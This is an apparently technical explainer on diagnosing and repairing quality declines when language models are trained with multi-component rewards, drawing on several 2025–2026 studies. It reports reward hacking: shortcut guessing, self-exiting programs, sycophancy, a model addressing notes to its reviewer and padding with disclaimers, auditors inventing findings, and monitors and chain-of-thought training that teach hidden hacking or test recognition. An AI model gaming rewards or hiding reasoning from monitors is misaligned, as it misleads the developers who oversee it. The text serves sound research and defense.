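A developer needs to know why a quality declined before changing the reward, because a fix for one cause can fail to address another. The usual causes are errors by the training judge, omissions from the rubric, and a way of combining the reward's components that favors some over others. For example, a better training judge won't restore concision if the rubric never mentions it.

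### The order of diagnosis

The evaluator should test the judge first, because the later tests rely on its scores.

1. A reference judge regrades stored responses from before and after the decline, using the same rubric. If the training judge's score rose while the reference judge's fell, judge error explains at least part of the decline.
2. The evaluator looks for a component or criterion that covers the quality that fell. If there isn't one, the reward omits it. Judges who don't have the rubric should then rate the earlier responses higher on that quality, even if judges with the rubric prefer the later ones.
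3. If the reward does cover the quality, the evaluator compares that component's score with the total. If the reference judge confirms that the component fell while the total rose, the combination is at fault.

Suppose the health model's rubric score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and its answer check falls from 0.60 to 0.50. With equal weights, the reward rises from 0.55 to 0.65. Judge error can't explain the fall in the answer check, which is a program that compares answers with known solutions. Neither can a gap in the reward, because the reward includes the answer check. The answer check could fall while the reward rose because the reward adds the two scores, and the gain in the rubric score more than offset the loss.

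A decline can have more than one cause. In Mahmoud's medical runs, switching to the better training judge removed more than half the fall in the overall rating, and the rest must have come from something else.

These tests suggest a likely cause, which a short training experiment can confirm. The developer returns to a checkpoint from before the decline began and trains two branches for the same number of steps, one with the original reward and one with only the suspected cause changed. If the quality falls in the first branch and holds steady in the second, the diagnosis is probably right. Each branch should be run with several random seeds, because the start of the decline varies a lot between runs that differ only in their seed.

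### How spread gives a component influence

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a component affects training only through the differences it creates within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each component correlates with the advantage:

correlation = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. The formula is exact for very large groups and approximate for small ones.

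If the components are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. If two such components have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.01) = 0.41 and correlates 0.97 with the first and 0.24 with the second. The first has four times the influence of the second, though a developer who gave both a weight of 0.5 might think they counted equally.

When two components of a reward conflict, training can lower one of them even though the reward includes it. If their correlation is −0.5, the advantage's correlation with the second component is −0.28, so responses that do well on that component tend to get below-average rewards.

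A component's spread also changes during training. A pass-or-fail check with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the responses pass, 0.22 when 5% pass and 0.14 when 98% pass. Early in training, a format check that half the responses pass can therefore outweigh a correctness check that few pass.

In the extreme case, every response in a group gets the same score, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *COPO*). In a composite reward, only the component without any spread drops out, and the others determine the advantages. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Suppose four wrong responses have total rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 because one has a small formatting fault. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, so the advantages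 are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. These are as large as the advantages that a large difference in quality would produce.

### Giving every component the same influence

Ichihara's remedy is to standardize each component within the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − mean of component k) / (standard deviation of component k)

With K uncorrelated components, each one's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two.

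The first test used a toy task with 50 options and three noisy rewards. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less variable rewards, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. But the same option is best on average under all three rewards, so the experiment shows that noise in one reward can slow learning but doesn't show training sacrificing one goal for another.

In their translation experiment, they trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using a reward that added an accuracy score (BLEURT) to a readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' translations with the starting model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

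| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 68.8% |

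With GRPO, accuracy fell for all three models while readability rose. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its translations was an English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy. A drop of a few hundredths in a component's score can therefore hide a complete failure at the task.

When Qwen was trained with MO-GRPO, neither component score changed by more than 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model in 88.8% of comparisons. Either the translations improved in a way that neither score measures, or the judge's preferences reflected something unrelated to translation quality.

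Standardizing a component's scores cancels any weight applied beforehand. Multiplying the component by 0.9 or by 0.1 gives the same standardized scores, so developers who want correctness to count more than format have to apply the weights afterward. Standardizing also magnifies small differences in a component's scores, even if they are only noise.

### When the easy component wins

Giving each component equal influence isn't enough if one is much easier to satisfy. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe two stages of this problem. The first, "profile aliasing", occurs because summing the components gives very different responses the same reward. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format. In the second, "shortcut lock-in",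 the policy learns the easy components first. Most of its responses then look alike and few are correct, so it has little to learn correctness from.

Even with unequal weights, different failures can produce the same composite reward. With the weights that *DEEPRUBRIC* uses for research reports, a report that meets 40% of its rubric and scores perfectly on everything else earns 0.7. So does a report that meets the whole rubric and the format rules but scores zero for citations and search.

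Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems, with one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two components together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Short, well-formatted wrong answers had become the most common kind of response.

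Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. A component's weight rises when its average is below that of the others, when its scores vary a lot, or when it has stopped improving. The first of these signals is

S = log(1 + exp(k(m − μ)))

where μ is the component's average score, m the average over all components and k a constant that sets how sharply the weights respond. Suppose accuracy is 0.10, format and length are both 0.95, k is 5, and the other two signals are equal for all three components. The weights become about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer with perfect format and length now earns 0.4, and a correct answer that fails both earns 2.6. With equal weights they would have earned 2 and 1.

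The table shows average scores out of 100 on three math benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier method of adjusting weights, and the table uses results from its more accurate version.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

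AMRP was the only method that improved accuracy over the starting model, but it had the lowest equal-weight average of the three trained models. Anyone who chose a method by that average would have picked one that made the model worse at math.

Equal weights don't always cause this. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started with an accuracy of only 8.5, and training with equal weights raised it to 15.9, while training with AMRP raised it to 18.6.

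### Giving one component priority

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is treating the components equally. They distinguish a primary reward, such as correctness, from an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Multi-reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the combined reward is worse, by the true standard, than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even when each component is perfectly accurate.

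Li and colleagues explain how with a mathematical model. Suppose a policy can either guess or work the problem out. Guessing always gives a short answer and is right 10% of the time. Working the problem out is right 91% of the time but gives a short answer only 10% of the time. With one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, guessing earns 1.10 on average and working the problem out earns 1.01. They prove that an idealized version of GRPO, which follows the average update, ends up always guessing regardless of where it starts. One of their simulations also includes a useless third behavior. Working the problem out becomes more common at first because it earns more than the useless behavior, but guessing later replaces it, so true quality rises and then falls.

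The obvious repair is a smaller weight for brevity. In this model, working the problem out wins if

ρ w_P > w_A

where w_P and w_A are the primary and auxiliary weights. The value ρ is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem succeeds when no response satisfying both components comes up, and it is 0.9 in the example. Brevity could then have a weight of up to 0.9. On a problem hard enough that ρ is 0.05, its weight would have to stay below 0.05. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. In their experiments, lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse without preventing it.

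One proposed fix is a gate, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. If correctness and brevity are worth one point each, guessing then earns 0.20 and working the problem out still earns 1.01. To choose which component gets priority, the method briefly trains the policy on each component alone and picks the one that changes it least, on the theory that an exploitable component causes a large shift toward some shortcut. It picked correctness in every setting tested. A developer who already knows which component matters most can skip this step.

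The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, on math and programming. Without the gate, policies learned to submit a bare guess for a brevity reward, to write programs that exited at once for a speed reward, and to negate their final answer to pass a check on its sign. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when the researchers used the gate and 22.0% when they added the rewards together. With the gate, its responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness, so it kept much of the brevity reward's benefit.

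The remedies partly contradict each other. Li and colleagues report that MO-GRPO collapses in the same way as a plain sum, because it still treats the components equally. Standardizing was reasonable for Ichihara and colleagues, who had two goals that both mattered and were scored on scales with different spreads. In Li's experiments, the components conflicted and one was much easier, and standardizing changes neither of those conditions. The method from Yuan and colleagues needs no primary component, but it would also put more weight on format if format lagged behind accuracy, unless the developer set preferred weights in advance.

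For most composite rewards with a verifiable answer, a gate on correctness is the best first choice. A gate does not help when the component it depends on is unreliable, because a response that fools the training judge would then earn all the other credit too.

### A search agent with a five-part reward

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small project that used one or a few graphics processors. Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before answering, on a linear combination of five reward components. The reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

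Verma's repair used a smooth gate, much like Li's, to tie credit for the other components to correctness. GDPO, which normalizes each component separately, failed in Verma's experiments, but Yuan and colleagues found that their adaptive weights also worked with it. The evidence against separate normalization is therefore stronger when developers rely on it alone.

Removing the extra components didn't work well either. An agent that Verma rewarded only for F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one, collapsed, while the agent rewarded for several components did not. Without rewards for behavior, agents also made large numbers of unnecessary tool calls. A component that helped cause one decline may be preventing another, so before deleting it, the developer should test how its removal affects the other measurements.

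When a run's reward rises but its evaluation scores fall, Verma advises looking at the reward's components first, then auditing the agent's behavior.

### What separate component curves can show

Logging each component separately adds almost no overhead, and in all of these cases it would have shown a problem that was not visible in the total. In Yuan's run, a developer would have seen accuracy fall within five steps while format and length approached their maximum.

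But averages don't show how the scores combine within a response. If half of all responses are correct and half are well formatted, these could be the same responses, or every response could have exactly one of the two qualities. The component curves and the total would be identical in both cases. The frequency of each combination is therefore worth logging too. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tracked the share of responses that were wrong but had the right format and length.

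The curves also don't show how much each component influences training. The evaluator can measure this by calculating the within-group correlation between each component and the advantage, as in Ichihara's formula. A negative correlation is an early warning, because it can appear before the component's average has fallen noticeably.

Component curves can't reveal that a judge is giving false credit, because false credit also raises the judge's curve. They also don't measure qualities that no component scores. To find out why such a quality changed, an evaluator has to measure it on the training responses and relate it to the reward.

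### Attributing a change to training pressures

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any property that some of a model's responses have, such as flattery or padding. The framework quantifies how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Their main aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove those pressures.

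Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a related approach a month earlier, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Their starting point is that breeding for one characteristic also changes others that tend to accompany it. For a trait that depends only on the text of a prompt and response, the change in its average level over a training step is

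ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of responses are padded, and a step makes each padded response 10% more likely. The others must become 2.5% less likely, and the share of padded responses rises to 22%. The covariance is 0.02, which matches the change. A trait measured inside the model, such as the strength of a concept in its activations, needs a second term because training may change how the model represents it.

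Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong option.

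In all the runs where suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Each question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess. A weak model can therefore raise its reward by copying the suggestions. Summing the covariances over 100 training steps closely reproduced the measured rise in sycophancy.

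That agreement is weak evidence about the cause, because the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. The match mainly confirms that the researchers could estimate the covariance from samples. Changing the accuracy of the hints while keeping the reward rule fixed changed how sycophantic the model became, which is stronger evidence about the cause.

An evaluator can use the same idea to ask which component of a reward favors a trait. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

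Cov(R, s) = Σₖ wₖ Cov(Rₖ, s)

For the health model, let s be 1 for a padded response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that within groups, padding has a covariance of −0.01 with the answer check and +0.04 with the rubric score. With weights of 0.5, its covariance with the total reward is −0.005 + 0.020 = 0.015. The reward therefore favors padding, entirely because of the rubric, while the answer check slightly reduces the covariance. This calculation needs only the stored training responses, their component scores and a way to label padding.

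Analyzing the reward is a good way to find a component that may have caused a decline, but it can miss habits that spread from one setting to another. OpenAI's models learned to use creature metaphors under the Nerdy instructions, where the reward favored them, and then used them elsewhere. Analyzing the reward on ordinary prompts would have revealed nothing. Soubki's ω captures such spread if the evaluator measures it on ordinary prompts, because it uses the policy's actual change in probabilities. It doesn't identify which reward caused the change, so the evaluator still needs a comparison run without the suspected component.

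### Choosing a repair

The easiest repair is to release an earlier checkpoint, chosen using the same signals that were used to find when the decline began. This suits a decline that began late, after most of the useful learning. If the reward and an important quality conflict from the first step, no checkpoint will do well on both, and the developer has to change the training.

A rollback returns to a checkpoint from before the problem and continues training from there. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a rollback in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in training environments where the prompt did mention one. It had also begun adding excessive disclaimers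 and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint before the model had learned these behaviors, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

The last step is essential because, if the developer resumes training with the same reward and tasks, the same pressures will act on the policy and the behavior will probably return at a slightly different training step.

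Some problems are too widespread to fix with one rollback. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and restored them only after they were fixed. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Developers should therefore record why anyone overrules a warning about a reward component.

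Reweighting or gating is the natural repair when the reward already measures the quality. If the reward omits the quality, this repair can help only indirectly, by weakening a component that works against it. Totals from before and after a change in weights aren't comparable, so the developer should judge the repair by the separate components and by measurements outside the reward. The same applies throughout an AMRP run, because the weights keep changing.

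The remaining option is to add the missing quality to the reward. This worked well when Ryu and colleagues rewarded necessary and correct sentences, but a new component can also create a new shortcut, as Anthropic's honesty reward did.

Sometimes a different kind of score is harder to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, one for how concerning its findings were and one for whether it identified the planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and used half of the training cases to test for false alarms. This reward was more robust, and the trained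 auditor rarely raised a false alarm.

### Keeping a measure out of the reward

A measure of a quality stops being independent evidence of that quality when it is added to the reward. The concision score was a gold score while it stayed outside the reward. Once training optimizes it, it becomes another proxy score, and a rise may mean only that the policy has found a way to raise the score without writing more concisely.

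Monitors for reward hacking have the same problem. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that detects hacking well at the start of training may later stop detecting it if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward. They propose directing what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

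A measure can also enter training by accident. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning out of the reward so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning, but it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can make evaluations badly misleading. It adds that selecting against observed reward hacking may favor hacking that is harder to notice.

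The developer should therefore keep a new measure out of training before adding the old one to the reward. The new measure should define the quality differently and use a different judge or, preferably, people, because a policy that has learned to exploit one judge will exploit it on new prompts too. The test prompts should also come from a different source. Redwood Research points out that training on examples that resemble the tests may teach a model to recognize when it is being tested.

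Rosu and Wang tracked how realistic the auditor's investigations were without rewarding realism, and their realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0. Because training did not optimize that score directly, the rise is better evidence of real improvement than the same rise in a rewarded score would have been.

Even a measure outside the reward gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between reward designs. After twenty attempts, the developer may have chosen a design whose faults the measure does not detect. For the health model, one sensible arrangement is to put a judge's count of unnecessary sentences into the reward, use a second judge's concision ratings to compare designs, and save the clinicians' ratings for the one design the developer intends to release.
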